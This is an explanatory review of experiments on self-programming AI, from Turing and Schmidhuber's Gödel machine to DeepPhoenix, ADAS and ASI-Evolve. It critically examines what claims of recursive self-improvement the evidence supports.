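# Self-Programming AI: What Experiments on Models That Modify Their Own Source Code Have and Have Not Shown

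## What does it mean for an AI system to rewrite its own code?

Self-programming AI is software that changes part of its own program and then runs in the changed form. Since 2022, researchers have built such systems around language models, which are neural networks that learn from large collections of text to continue a text and can therefore also write code. They give the model a copy of the code that defines or runs it, ask for a modified version, and keep that version if it scores better on a test. The idea is older than these systems. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, the mathematician Turing (1947) imagined instruction tables that could modify themselves until they had changed "out of all recognition", though he added that letting a machine alter its own instructions "does not get us very far" (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent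 Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

How far the recent experiments have moved from Turing's mechanism towards Good's intelligence explosion depends heavily on which part of a system they changed.

### The parts that an edit can reach

Each system is built around a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input text into an output text. The network's *weights* are the numbers in this calculation that training adjusts. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights contain everything the network has learned. The network's *architecture settings* are the choices in code that fix its shape, such as the number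 and width of its layers.

An ordinary program called the *scaffold* surrounds the network. It holds the prompts, the tools (such as a command line) and the rules for calling the model and using its answers. A language model together with a scaffold that lets it act over many steps is an *agent*. Two more pieces of code are usually outside the agent. The *evaluator* tests and scores each changed version, and the *outer loop* chooses which version to change next and which versions to keep.

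A *self-modification* is a change that a system makes to its own code, scaffold or weights. The natural description, "the model changed itself", covers very different events.

A model that rewrites its own code might edit an architecture setting. *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (Sheng and Padmanabhan, 2022) gives an example in which changing one number in one line widens one kind of layer from 1,024 to 1,331. The wider layer needs more weights than the old network has, so the training program has to start again with a fresh network, losing what the old one had learned, unless someone also writes code to carry the old weights across. An edit to the training code, such as one that changes how fast the weights move or the order of the examples, doesn't alter the network's shape, but it also takes effect only after a new training run, which is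 expensive for a large model.

The phrase "rewrite its own code" applies even more loosely to weights. A language model writes training examples or instructions for a training run, and an ordinary training program then changes the weights.

Many of the experiments change only the scaffold. The network inside is then a *frozen model*, a language model whose weights stay unchanged throughout the experiment. A scaffold edit takes effect at the next call and needs no training run, which partly explains why this approach is popular. Because the network itself doesn't change, any gain in score comes from using it better.

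An edit to the evaluator changes how the system is scored, so the score can rise even if nothing else changes. Editing the outer loop changes how the search proceeds without changing any individual version. Experimenters can prevent the system from editing either one. For instance, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let an agent rewrite its own scaffold but kept the outer loop fixed.

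A model can also write the code of a *sub-model*, a separate neural network that does some other task. Because this doesn't change the main model's code, improving a sub-model is not in itself self-modification.

### Propose, test, keep

The experiments vary a common procedure:

1. The *improver*, the part of the system that proposes changes to a program, receives the current code and returns a modified copy.
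2. The outer loop runs the copy and throws it away if it crashes.
3. The evaluator sets the copy a number of tasks and gives it a score.
4. The outer loop compares the score with that of the current version and keeps or discards the copy.
5. The improver starts again from whichever version the outer loop selects.

Systems differ in how many copies they try per round and in what they do with the copies that perform worse. Some delete them, while others store earlier versions in an *archive* that new versions can branch from.

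Here is an invented case. A frozen model solves short programming exercises, each of which comes with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs. The scaffold does very little:

```
answer = model(exercise)
submit(answer)
```

The evaluator sets 50 exercises, and the program solves 20. The improver receives these two lines and returns a longer version:

```
answer = model(exercise)
error = run_samples(answer)
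if error:
    answer = model(exercise + answer + error)
submit(answer)
```

The new program tests its answer on the sample inputs and, if something fails, shows the model the error message and lets it try once more. The program runs without crashing and solves 26 exercises, so the outer loop keeps it. In the next round, the improver proposes two versions. One crashes because of a misspelt variable name. The other retries ten times, runs out of time on the hard exercises and solves 24. The outer loop discards both.

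A rise of six may be due to chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same program gets different scores on different runs. If the original program had an independent 40% chance of solving each exercise, it would score between 17 and 23 in about two-thirds of runs, and the best of eight identical copies would average about 25. A loop that tries eight edits and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore tend to show progress even when none of them improves the program. One remedy is to compute the final score on *held-out tasks*, which are never used to choose between versions.

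The example also doesn't specify which program prompts the model for the next edit. If a separate script does this and never changes, the retry can make the system better at exercises but not at editing. If the request goes through the same scaffold that is being edited, proposed edits also get a second attempt, provided there is a way to test them, and a gain on exercises might improve later edits.

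### The Gödel machine

A system could in theory use proofs instead of tests to decide which edits to keep. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical computer that rewrites its software only after proving that the change raises expected utility. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine's initial software consists of a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms, statements in formal logic that describe what each hardware instruction does, how the environment may behave, what counts as success, and the initial software itself. Schmidhuber points out that including a complete description of a program inside that same program raises no fundamental problem of circularity, since some programs can print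 their own text.

Success takes the form of a utility function. A typical one is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

The formula gives the machine's expected total reward from the present step $t$ to its last step $T$. Here $s$ is the machine's present state, including all its modifiable code, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

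The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewriting program and a proof. It continues until some proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which in simplified form is

$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present software and go on searching})$$

The machine then runs the rewriting program, which may overwrite the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher.

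The "go on searching" option on the right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a proof of the inequality also proves that waiting for a better rewrite would not yield more utility. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal for the given utility function, assuming that the axioms are consistent. Because $u$ counts all later reward, the proof must also account for the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so the design needs no additional level for improving the improver.

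The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not compute either one exactly, and this can be easy. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where all reward comes from repeatedly pressing a lever, while the initial problem solver goes through a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

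### Why experiments replaced proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and a Gödel machine will never adopt them. Schmidhuber does not think this should worry anyone, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept as a description of engineering, since people routinely adopt changes without proof because they tried them and they worked.

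The time the search takes is a more immediate obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, a proof-writing program of length $l$ gets a share $K^{-l}$ of the search time, so the search takes roughly $K^{l}$ times as long as running that program alone. For a program of only 20 instructions from a set of 10, the factor is $10^{20}$, and $10^{20}$ steps take about three thousand years at a billion steps per second. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to shrink the factor, but it has to find the first such proof with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber ends his paper by leaving open which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

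For an agent built on a language model, even stating the axioms is difficult. A proof that the retry edit raises expected utility would need a formal description of the exercises that future users will bring, and it is hard to see where anyone would get one. It would also have to derive how a network with billions of weights responds to error messages it has never processed. Every weight is available as a number, but there is no known general way to work out the network's answer without running it. Zhang and colleagues regard proving that a change is beneficial as impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. They note that a testing tool that helps a coding agent in one set-up may confuse it in another.

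The Gödel machine can use some observations in its proofs. One of its instructions turns a recorded state of the machine into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. A proof can therefore include a record of past runs, but that record proves nothing about future exercises unless other axioms connect them to the past runs.

Schmidhuber had used tests himself in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm periodically reviewed a learner's whole life and undid self-modifications that had not led to faster gains in reward. He ranked it below the Gödel machine because it measures a change's usefulness after it is made and does not necessarily favour the provably best one. He also saw that, in principle, measuring what a way of behaving is worth over an entire life takes the entire life and leaves no time to try another. A practical test therefore has to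 be short and stand in for something much longer. In the invented case, the evaluator found that one version solved 26 of 50 exercises, whereas a proof would have covered everything the system would ever do, including later rewrites.

Testing brings back another problem that the optimality theorem had removed. A loop that keeps only the best version so far can get stuck on a program that no single edit improves, even when a better program is several edits away. One way to address this is to keep an archive of earlier versions and build on those too.

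### Four claims about a system that edits itself

Since a test result covers so much less than a proof, a lot depends on what a researcher concludes from it. Reports of self-programming AI make, or suggest, four claims of rising strength:

1. *Working self-modification*: the system can edit itself and still run.
2. *Task gain*: the edit raises the score on some task.
3. *Recursive self-improvement*: the edit also makes the system better at making further edits.
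4. *Open-ended self-improvement*: such gains continue, with no fixed ceiling set by the designers.

A single demonstration is enough to show working self-modification, even if the program only changes a comment in its own file. Showing task gain requires comparing the original and modified programs on held-out tasks with the same computing budget. The retry program calls the model up to twice per exercise, and the original might also have solved 26 exercises if it had two attempts at each.

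A rising score is not enough to show recursive self-improvement, because a loop whose improver never changes can also raise a score for a hundred rounds. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursive improvement, and that gains on tasks need separate criteria from gains in the procedure that produces updates. A direct test would give the old and new versions the same program to improve and the same number of attempts, then compare the results. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a better score on coding tests indicates a better self-editor, since editing an agent's code is a coding task. That is plausible up to a point, but fixing a fault that someone else has described is a different skill from deciding what in an agent is worth changing, and an edit could improve one without affecting the other.

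No finite experiment can establish open-ended self-improvement, and a run of steady gains is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. A system that gains 10 points in its first round and half as much in each later round would improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Recursion does not rule this out, because the remaining improvements may become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. In a September 2026 survey, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Wu and colleagues conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

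## What did the 2022 experiment on a model that edits its own source code do?

*An Initial Look at Self-Reprogramming Artificial Intelligence* (Sheng, 2022), released in April 2022, reported an early test of the weakest of these claims, working self-modification. Sheng trained a small language model to edit the lines of code that set its own architecture, built and trained a new network from the edited lines, and repeated this loop ten times. Sheng named the system DeepPhoenix and described it as fully self-reprogramming. A February 2023 revision, with a new title and Shankar Padmanabhan as second author, drops the word "fully" and makes the slightly more modest claim of presenting "the first practical implementation of a self-programming AI system". In the revision, the model also writes small image-classification networks, but only the experiment on its own code bears on self-modification.

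### A small network and four numbers

Sheng's starting network belongs to the T5 family of language models. It has a stack of layers called the encoder, which processes the input text, and another called the decoder, which generates the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each stack has two layers, and each layer has eight attention heads, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and a feedforward part 1,024 units wide.

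In simplified form, the source code that the network learns to edit looks like this:

```
settings = load_settings("codet5-small")
settings.encoder_layers = 2
settings.decoder_layers = 2
settings.width = 1024
model = new_network(settings)
```

The first line loads the default settings of CodeT5, an existing model for programming tasks, but none of its weights. The last line builds a network of the chosen shape and sets its weights to random numbers. The model therefore starts with no knowledge of programming or anything else.

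The network learns only from a dataset that Sheng generated with a script. The script writes a short program like the one above with random settings: 1 to 8 encoder layers, 1 to 8 decoder layers, 1 to 16 attention heads, and a width between 64 and 4,096. It then makes one random change, either moving one of the three counts up or down by one or raising or lowering the width by 1% to 50%. The network is trained to produce the changed program from the original.

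The edit from 1,024 to 1,331 appears to be one of these training pairs. Sheng's caption describes the width as randomly increased by 30%, which matches the edit (1,024 × 1.3 = 1,331.2). Nothing indicates that a trained model proposed the edit or that the wider network performed better.

The sampled ranges allow at most 8 × 8 × 16 × 4,033 = 4,129,792 starting configurations (this reference's own arithmetic). If the percentages are whole numbers, only 106 programs at most lie within one edit of any given configuration, six that change a count and 100 that change the width.

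Sheng calls DeepPhoenix "unconstrained in its ability to modify its own programming". That is true of the loop, which accepts any program that runs, but seems unlikely to be true of the model, which was trained only on tiny programs that differ in four numbers. A dozen lines of ordinary code could produce the same 106 edits without a neural network.

### One round of the algorithm

Sheng sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1 and adds some details in the text. Put together, they amount to this:

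```
source = starting source code
repeat 10 times:
    model = new network built from source
    train model on the random-edit dataset
    repeat 8 times:
        ask model for 8 edited copies of source
        discard the copies that crash
        for each remaining copy:
            build its network and train it briefly
            score = average loss in that brief training
        if the lowest score beats that of source:
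            source = the copy with the lowest score
```

In the first round, the network trains on the dataset until it can write edited programs. The loop then runs the network on its own source code eight times, and each run produces an edited copy. The copies vary because the network picks its tokens partly at random. One might add a decoder layer, and another might reduce the width by 12%.

Each copy defines a new, untrained network, so the loop cannot test it by setting it a task. Instead, the loop trains each network for one epoch, or a single pass, on the first 1,024 examples of the dataset and records the average *loss*, the error that training reduces. Loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Sheng uses this trial as a quick stand-in for how well the network would do after full training.

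The copy with the lowest average loss becomes the source for the next batch of eight, and the same trained model keeps proposing edits. After eight batches, the loop builds a network from the surviving source and trains it in full. That network then proposes the edits in the next round. Ten rounds therefore allow up to 640 short trials and 80 accepted edits.

Although short, the trial is a fairly sensible test. The network trains on each of the 1,024 examples only once, so it can't lower its loss by memorising them. All candidates also train on the same examples, so none benefits from an easier set. Luck still affects the comparison because each candidate starts from its own random weights, and a good draw can make mediocre settings look better than they are.

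In Algorithm 1 as printed, the best candidate always replaces the current source code, even if it is worse. The text adds a rule that the loop keeps the current code if every candidate does worse. Without this rule, a batch of eight bad edits would degrade the system.

If one random edit in five helps, the chance that all eight candidates in a batch fail to help is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so a batch has an 83% chance of including at least one helpful edit (this reference's own arithmetic). That chance is 57% if one edit in ten helps, and 15% if one in fifty does. Nobody has measured the real proportion of helpful edits, and it should fall as the settings get better. But two layers per stack is near the bottom of a range that goes up to eight, so the early rounds probably had room to improve. A loop like this one can keep making progress for quite a while even if the improver picks edits at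 random.

### What a new version inherits

Over ten rounds of self-modification, only four numbers, the settings from the winning edit, pass from one network to the next. The weights don't carry over, so each new network has to learn the editing task again from the same dataset and with the same training program. The trial and the selection rule also stay the same.

This still counts as self-modification, because the edited lines define the network that does the editing in the next round. But each edit can improve only the successor of the network that proposed it, so "the model improved itself" would be a misleading summary.

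In the abstract of the revised version, Sheng and Padmanabhan go further and list "learning dynamics" among the properties that their model can modify. Algorithm 1 allows this, because the loop uses a training function if the source code defines one. But the printed source code defines none, the dataset contains no edits to one, and the authors report no case in which the model changed the learning speed, the order of its examples or its objective. An edit to the network's width could count as an edit to the learning dynamics, since a wider network learns at a different pace, but then the phrase would add nothing to "model architecture", which is also on the list.

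The first version of Sheng's paper describes the results as "easily extendable" to models that modify their data pipelines, learning dynamics and objectives, and leaves that extension to future work. "Easily" seems optimistic, because the dataset would need examples of training code and the loop would need a different way to compare candidates. Algorithm 1 lets each candidate define the dataset for its own trial, so a candidate that switched to easier examples would get a lower loss without being more capable.

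The part that the model left alone may also have offered larger gains. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019), a paper on automating the choice of a network's shape, cites a comparison on a standard set of small images. Better training techniques, longer training and more channels (roughly, wider layers) together raised accuracy by 3%, while choosing the best architecture raised it by less than 1%. The comparison applies only loosely here, because it used images rather than code and the 3% gain came partly with extra width. Still, it suggests that four architecture settings are a narrow place to look for gains.

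### Training on random edits

Oddly, the network learns from changes that the script picks at random. The script doesn't test whether a change helps, so the dataset doesn't label any edit as good or bad. The trials do measure whether edits help, but their results never go back into the training data. Sheng acknowledges that the refinement is "more or less random" and credits the improvement to the trials.

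A random target also puts a floor under the loss. Suppose that the script picks each of the four settings equally often, goes up as often as down, and uses whole percentages. Even a perfect model cannot know which edit the script made. It can only give each possible edit its true probability, and its average loss per example is then

$$\ln 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 100 \approx 1.386 + 0.520 + 1.151 \approx 3.06$$

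The first term is the uncertainty about which setting changes. The second is the uncertainty about the direction when the setting is one of the three counts, which happens three times in four. The last is the uncertainty about which of a hundred new widths the script chose. Together they come to 3.06 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms (this reference's own arithmetic). No model can remove this uncertainty, which is equal to that of a choice between 21 equally likely edits. Researchers usually report loss as an average per token. If the edited program is 100 tokens long, the lowest possible average loss is only about 0.03 nats per token, because the model simply copies all the other tokens.

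A network that reaches this floor, the best possible result on the measure DeepPhoenix optimises, has learned to copy the program correctly and to change one number at random, at the same rates as the script. This is the main reason the experiment can't support a claim of recursive self-improvement. A later network with a lower loss imitates random edits more closely, but that doesn't make its edits more useful.

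Lower loss could still improve self-editing by reducing crashes. A poorly trained network will sometimes write programs that crash, and each crash wastes a candidate. If half of an early network's copies crashed, a batch would contain four working edits instead of eight. If one edit in five were helpful, the chance of getting at least one helpful edit in a batch would be 59% instead of 83%. A later network that made no such mistakes would recover the difference. This would be a recursive gain, but a small one that ends once every copy runs. Sheng does not report how many candidates crashed in early and late rounds, so even this limited gain is a conjecture.

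### The reported result and its missing controls

Sheng presents the outcome in a graph of the loss of successive networks during full training, starting with the default, Model 0. The graph omits the first three training steps because their extreme values would have stretched the scale. According to the caption, later models tend to have lower losses at the start, middle and end of training. The text gives no loss values and does not list the settings the search arrived at. The revised version repeats word for word the conclusion that, over several rounds, the reprogrammed models "tend to achieve increasingly favorable performance".

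The experiment gives good evidence that self-modification worked, because the edited programs ran and the new networks trained and produced further edits. Performance on the task probably improved too, since it would be surprising if up to 640 trials from such a small starting network had found nothing better. The graph doesn't show where any gain came from, how large it was compared with chance, or whether it would appear on new examples. Answering each of these questions would require a different control.

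Replacing the trained model with a script that makes random edits would test whether the model was responsible for the gain. The rest of the loop would stay the same, including the number of candidates, the short trials and the ten full training runs. If the curves fell just as far, the language model would have contributed nothing to the gain. An equal drop seems the most likely result, since the model learned from the output of such a script. The script might even do better, because its programs would never crash.

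Random search has matched more elaborate systems than this one. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search with early stopping, which draws architectures at random and stops training the weak ones early. On two benchmarks, it did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that learns which architectures to propose. Lindauer and Hutter also recommend a simpler baseline, which is to draw one architecture at random and return it without any search. In the 2022 experiment, such a draw would have more than two encoder layers three times out of four. If an average draw also beat Model 0, much of the apparent progress would be due to a weak starting point.

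Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would help show whether the gain was due to chance. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, here the initial weights and the edits the model writes. Training Model 0 from several seeds would show how much its loss curve varies when the design stays the same. Repeating the whole ten-round process would show whether later models improve reliably or improved only by luck in one run. Lindauer and Hutter advise reporting the average and the spread over several seeds, and mention that they sometimes needed several runs of the same code to reproduce a published result. Without a measure of spread, a reader can't tell how much to rely on the words "tend to".

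Held-out loss, measured on examples not used in training or selection, would show whether the later networks are better at the task or only better at fitting their training data. The short trial rules out memorisation because it makes a single pass over the data, but the graph shows full training. If full training repeated the same examples, a larger network could lower its loss by memorising which random edit went with which program. A training loss below the floor of 3.06 nats per example calculated above would be a sign of this, or of a script that doesn't fit the assumptions, because no model can predict the edits that well on new examples. Selection is less of a concern. Every trial is judged on the same 1,024 examples, so the settings could in principle fit the quirks of those examples, but there is little room for that with only four numbers to adjust.

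The trials also give every candidate the same number of examples, whatever its size. A network with eight layers per stack does several times as much computation per example as one with two, so it may score higher because it uses more computation. Lindauer and Hutter suggest reporting performance as a function of the computing resources used. Comparing candidates given equal amounts of computation would show whether the search found better designs or mostly bigger ones.

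None of these controls was new in 2022, and retraining networks this small should take little compute. But omissions like Sheng's were common. Lindauer and Hutter decline to name papers with flawed experiments, including their own, and say that anyone who opens five recent papers in the field at random will very likely find most of the pitfalls they describe.

### Was it the first?

The claim to be first depends on what counts as a program. Self-programming had been a research topic for years, and *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) introduced a special issue of a journal devoted to it. There were also working systems. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm ran on computers in the 1990s and changed how a learner behaved, which is hard to distinguish from a practical implementation of self-modification.

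*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) is a closer rival and describes a neural network that keeps changing its own weights while it runs. They call a network's weight matrix "its program", and by that definition their network programs itself more directly than DeepPhoenix does, since it needs no outside loop to retrain it from scratch. But they also write that there had been "few if any practical studies" of such networks, which supports the view that working examples were rare. Sheng and Padmanabhan cite Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but neither of these two papers.

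Neural architecture search already had programs that designed networks, including networks that proposed architectures for other networks. DeepPhoenix adds a closed loop, in which each newly designed network proposes the next design. The published claim, "First practical implementation of a self-programming AI system", is too broad. Nothing in this earlier work contradicts a much narrower claim, that DeepPhoenix is the first language model to edit the source code of its own architecture and then be replaced by the result. It is also odd to call the system practical when a short random script could probably do the same job.

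### The authors' limits and plans

In the first version of the paper, Sheng calls the experiments preliminary and the implementation basic, and says that, for simplicity, the models were not trained on a full collection of computer code. Sheng also says the system can improve only if the model can work out from its starting dataset how to improve its source code. This is a more serious limitation than Sheng suggests, because a dataset of random edits contains no knowledge of how to improve the code.

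In the revised version, Sheng and Padmanabhan propose two extensions. The first is to train the model on a large collection of code, so that it can go beyond changing four numbers, handle different programming styles and combine existing ideas into new ways of improving itself. The second is an actor-critic method, in which a second model, the critic, learns to score the first model's output, and the scores are used to adjust the first model's weights. If the critic learned from the results of the trials, the model would get some information it now lacks about which edits help. These extensions would make the model better at improving itself, but the experiment would still need the missing controls. The comparison with random edits would also be more interesting, because there would then be a reason to expect a difference.

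The two authors submitted their paper to ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Sheng (2024), in *From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents*, took a different approach to self-improvement, giving a version of GPT-4 access to a computer's command line without changing the network itself. The model writes tools for its own later use, such as programs for viewing files, editing them, and searching the internet. The paper's short overview of self-improving AI mentions the Gödel machine and a more recent scaffold-editing system, but not DeepPhoenix.

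The new approach avoids two of the earlier difficulties, because GPT-4 had already learned from a great deal of code and a new tool works immediately. It also drops the evaluator, so no test decides which tools to keep. In the file-editing case, a person asked for each tool and specified what it should do, down to the names of the editor's functions. Sheng calls the agent recursively self-improving because simple tools can help it build better ones, but warns that the case studies may be "cherry-picked" and are not experimentally rigorous. The case studies show that the tools ran, but don't measure how much better the agent became with them.

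## What happens when a model writes the code of other models?

Sheng and Padmanabhan's second experiment was on small image classifiers. Its results are easier to interpret than a loss on random edits, because a classifier labels each image either correctly or incorrectly.

### Image classifiers built by random edits

This experiment used a T5 network trained on a new dataset of random edits. Each example pairs a classifier's code with a copy in which one of four settings is raised or lowered: the number of hidden layers (1 to 8), their size (16 to 1,024 units), the number of convolutional layers (0 to 8) or the number of channels in them (16 to 512). A hidden layer connects every input to every unit. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, so it can detect the same edge or stroke anywhere. Each channel detects a different pattern.

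The search starts from a classifier with one hidden layer of 16 units. The loop works much as before, but it trains each candidate for two passes over part of an image dataset and picks the one with the highest accuracy on different images.

Sheng and Padmanabhan report that accuracy rose from about 92% to 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 20% to 70% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and from about 70% to 87% on EMNIST (handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes).

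It isn't clear what these ranges compare. The MNIST rise happened "within one training epoch" and the other two "over four epochs", but the paper uses "epoch" both for a pass over the training data and for a round of the search. If the four epochs are training passes, part of each rise is what any network gains from longer training. If they are rounds, the rise reflects changes in design. For MNIST, "epoch" probably means a training pass, because one of the paper's captions says that the loss curves barely improved, since even the starting network did well.

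The networks also grew. In the paper's one example of a search result, the model added two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, which shrinks the image between layers. The new classifier has about 714,000 weights, about twelve times the 58,000 or so that the original would have with the same 62 outputs (this reference's own arithmetic). On CIFAR-10, the average size of the best classifier rose significantly over ten rounds.

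Some of the CIFAR-10 gain must still come from better design, because a network with 16 hidden units is very unlikely to reach 70% on colour photographs however long it trains. Most of the design improvement was probably the adoption of convolution, which image researchers had used for decades. Most candidates in the first round had no convolutional layers, but within four rounds every network had at least two. The hidden layers also grew larger, but their number rarely increased.

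As in the experiment on its own code, the model's proposals were random, and the loop selected among them by keeping the most accurate copy. The paper's statement that the model "consistently chose to increase convolutional layer counts" therefore gives the model too much credit. Average performance also depended more on the number of candidates per round than on the number of rounds, which fits a search that picks the best of many random proposals.

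Training the starting network for as many passes as the final one would separate the effect of design from that of training time, and testing a plain network with as many weights as the final one would separate the effect of design from that of size. The paper reports neither comparison. It also doesn't compare the search with random draws from the same ranges. If the script draws uniformly, eight in nine of those draws would include at least one convolutional layer.

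The paper reports that its MNIST result was about 1.5 points below the best of the time, its EMNIST result about 10 points below, and its CIFAR-10 result far behind. It attributes these gaps to the simple type of network and the greedy search over random changes. Li and Talwalkar had reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10 in 2019 by random search within a better set of candidate designs.

Sheng and Padmanabhan describe the sub-models as a way for the system to extend itself with new abilities. This is fair in the sense that a programmer who writes a chess program has extended their own abilities. But the classifiers' accuracy only determines which classifier is kept. It doesn't change the weights, code or training data of the model that proposes the edits, so after ten rounds that model is exactly as good at proposing edits as it was at the start. In the experiment where the model edited its own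 code, the winning edit did at least define the model that proposed the next edits.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search is an older field that automated the same task. Li and Talwalkar divide each of its methods into a search space (the designs it can reach), a search method (how it picks among them) and an evaluation method (how it scores each one). Some early systems used these scores to train the network that proposed the designs. That network learned which designs worked, unlike the 2022 model, but it still didn't redesign itself.

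The first systems fully trained every candidate network, which took thousands of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later methods shared one set of weights among all candidates, which cut the computation to about that of training a single network.

Random search with early stopping, which had matched ENAS, did worse than the more advanced method DARTS when given similar computing resources. When Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing to random search, it came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a new best result for architecture search on a standard language benchmark. This suggests that much of the success of architecture search came from the search space, which people had designed, and from evaluating candidates with little computation.

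### A fixed agent that programs other agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) searched for scaffolds instead of networks in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Their *meta-agent*, an agent that designs other agents, used GPT-4, while the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Neither model's weights changed during the search.

The meta-agent starts with an archive of hand-designed agents and their scores. It describes a new idea, writes it as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, and reviews the design twice for novelty. The evaluator runs the agent on validation questions, and the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair errors. The new agent then goes into the archive, which the meta-agent reads before designing the next one.

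After 30 rounds on each subject, Hu and colleagues tested the best resulting agents on held-out questions. They scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent, and 53.4% on multilingual maths, against 39.0%. The gains on general knowledge (65.9% to 69.6%) and graduate-level science (31.6% to 34.6%) were smaller, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Agents designed for the maths test scored up to 69.5% on a different maths test, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

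These gains are better controlled than those of the 2022 classifiers, because the compared agents all use the same model and the search did not use the final questions. Still, as with the invented retry program, some of the gain may come from calling the model more often. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) retested the method in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* and found that the designed agents cost more per question than the starting ones. On two of four datasets, the best design repaid its cost only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did.

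They also tested whether the archive helps. When the meta-agent saw every earlier design, the agents it produced averaged 52.2 on the test questions. The average was 55.9 when it saw only the seven starting agents, and so could not learn from its own earlier designs, and 55.2 when it saw the seven best designs so far. The best starting agent scored 49.0. The ranking is uncertain because each condition had three runs and scores varied widely between runs, but the results give little sign that the archive made the meta-agent a better designer.

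Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a modern counterpart to the random-search result. They asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. In agent design, this did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs. On nine mathematical problems with equal budgets, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and a version that showed the model some earlier programs did so on six. Changing the problem mattered more than the choice of method. On one of the nine, where lower is better, searching had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow more kinds of solution, all three methods reached 0.3482.

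Hu and colleagues keep the meta-agent's own code and prompt fixed throughout the search. They note that the meta-agent is itself an agent, so the method could in principle improve it too, but they leave this to future work.

### ASI-Evolve

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of search to network architectures, training data and learning algorithms. The lead author and several co-authors are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

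The system starts each round by drawing past experiments from a database and looking up related lessons from human research in a "cognition base". A language model in the role of researcher then writes a new program and explains the reason for it. An engineer module runs and scores the program, and an analyser condenses the logs into a short report for the database.

The architecture search focused on *linear attention*. In ordinary attention, a network compares each token with every earlier one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention architecture.

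Over 1,773 rounds, the system tested candidates with about 20 million weights, then promising ones with 340 million. Its score combined training loss, benchmark results and a language model's opinion of the code. At the larger size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. The authors trained five of them with 1.3 billion weights and tested them on eight accuracy benchmarks that had guided the search and six new ones. The best overall was a design named FusionGatedFIRNet:

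| Network | Average on the 8 search benchmarks | Average on the 6 new benchmarks | Average on all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The figures in the press come from the last column. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports a gain of 0.97 points against 0.34 "achieved by a human" and concludes that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself. Neither figure measures speed, and the system that ran the search did not improve itself. The 0.34 points are Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet. Mamba2 comes from a different family of networks, so its lead doesn't measure how much people improve DeltaNet when they try to.

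Most of the 0.97-point gain comes from the benchmarks that guided the search, where the gain was 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on the new ones. Another finalist gained 0.66 points on the new benchmarks, so the improvement does seem to transfer, but the paper reports one score per network, with no measure of spread. One of the new benchmarks, QA4MRE, has only 120 questions. Six more correct answers on it would raise the overall average by 0.36 points, which is more than Mamba2's lead (this report's calculation).

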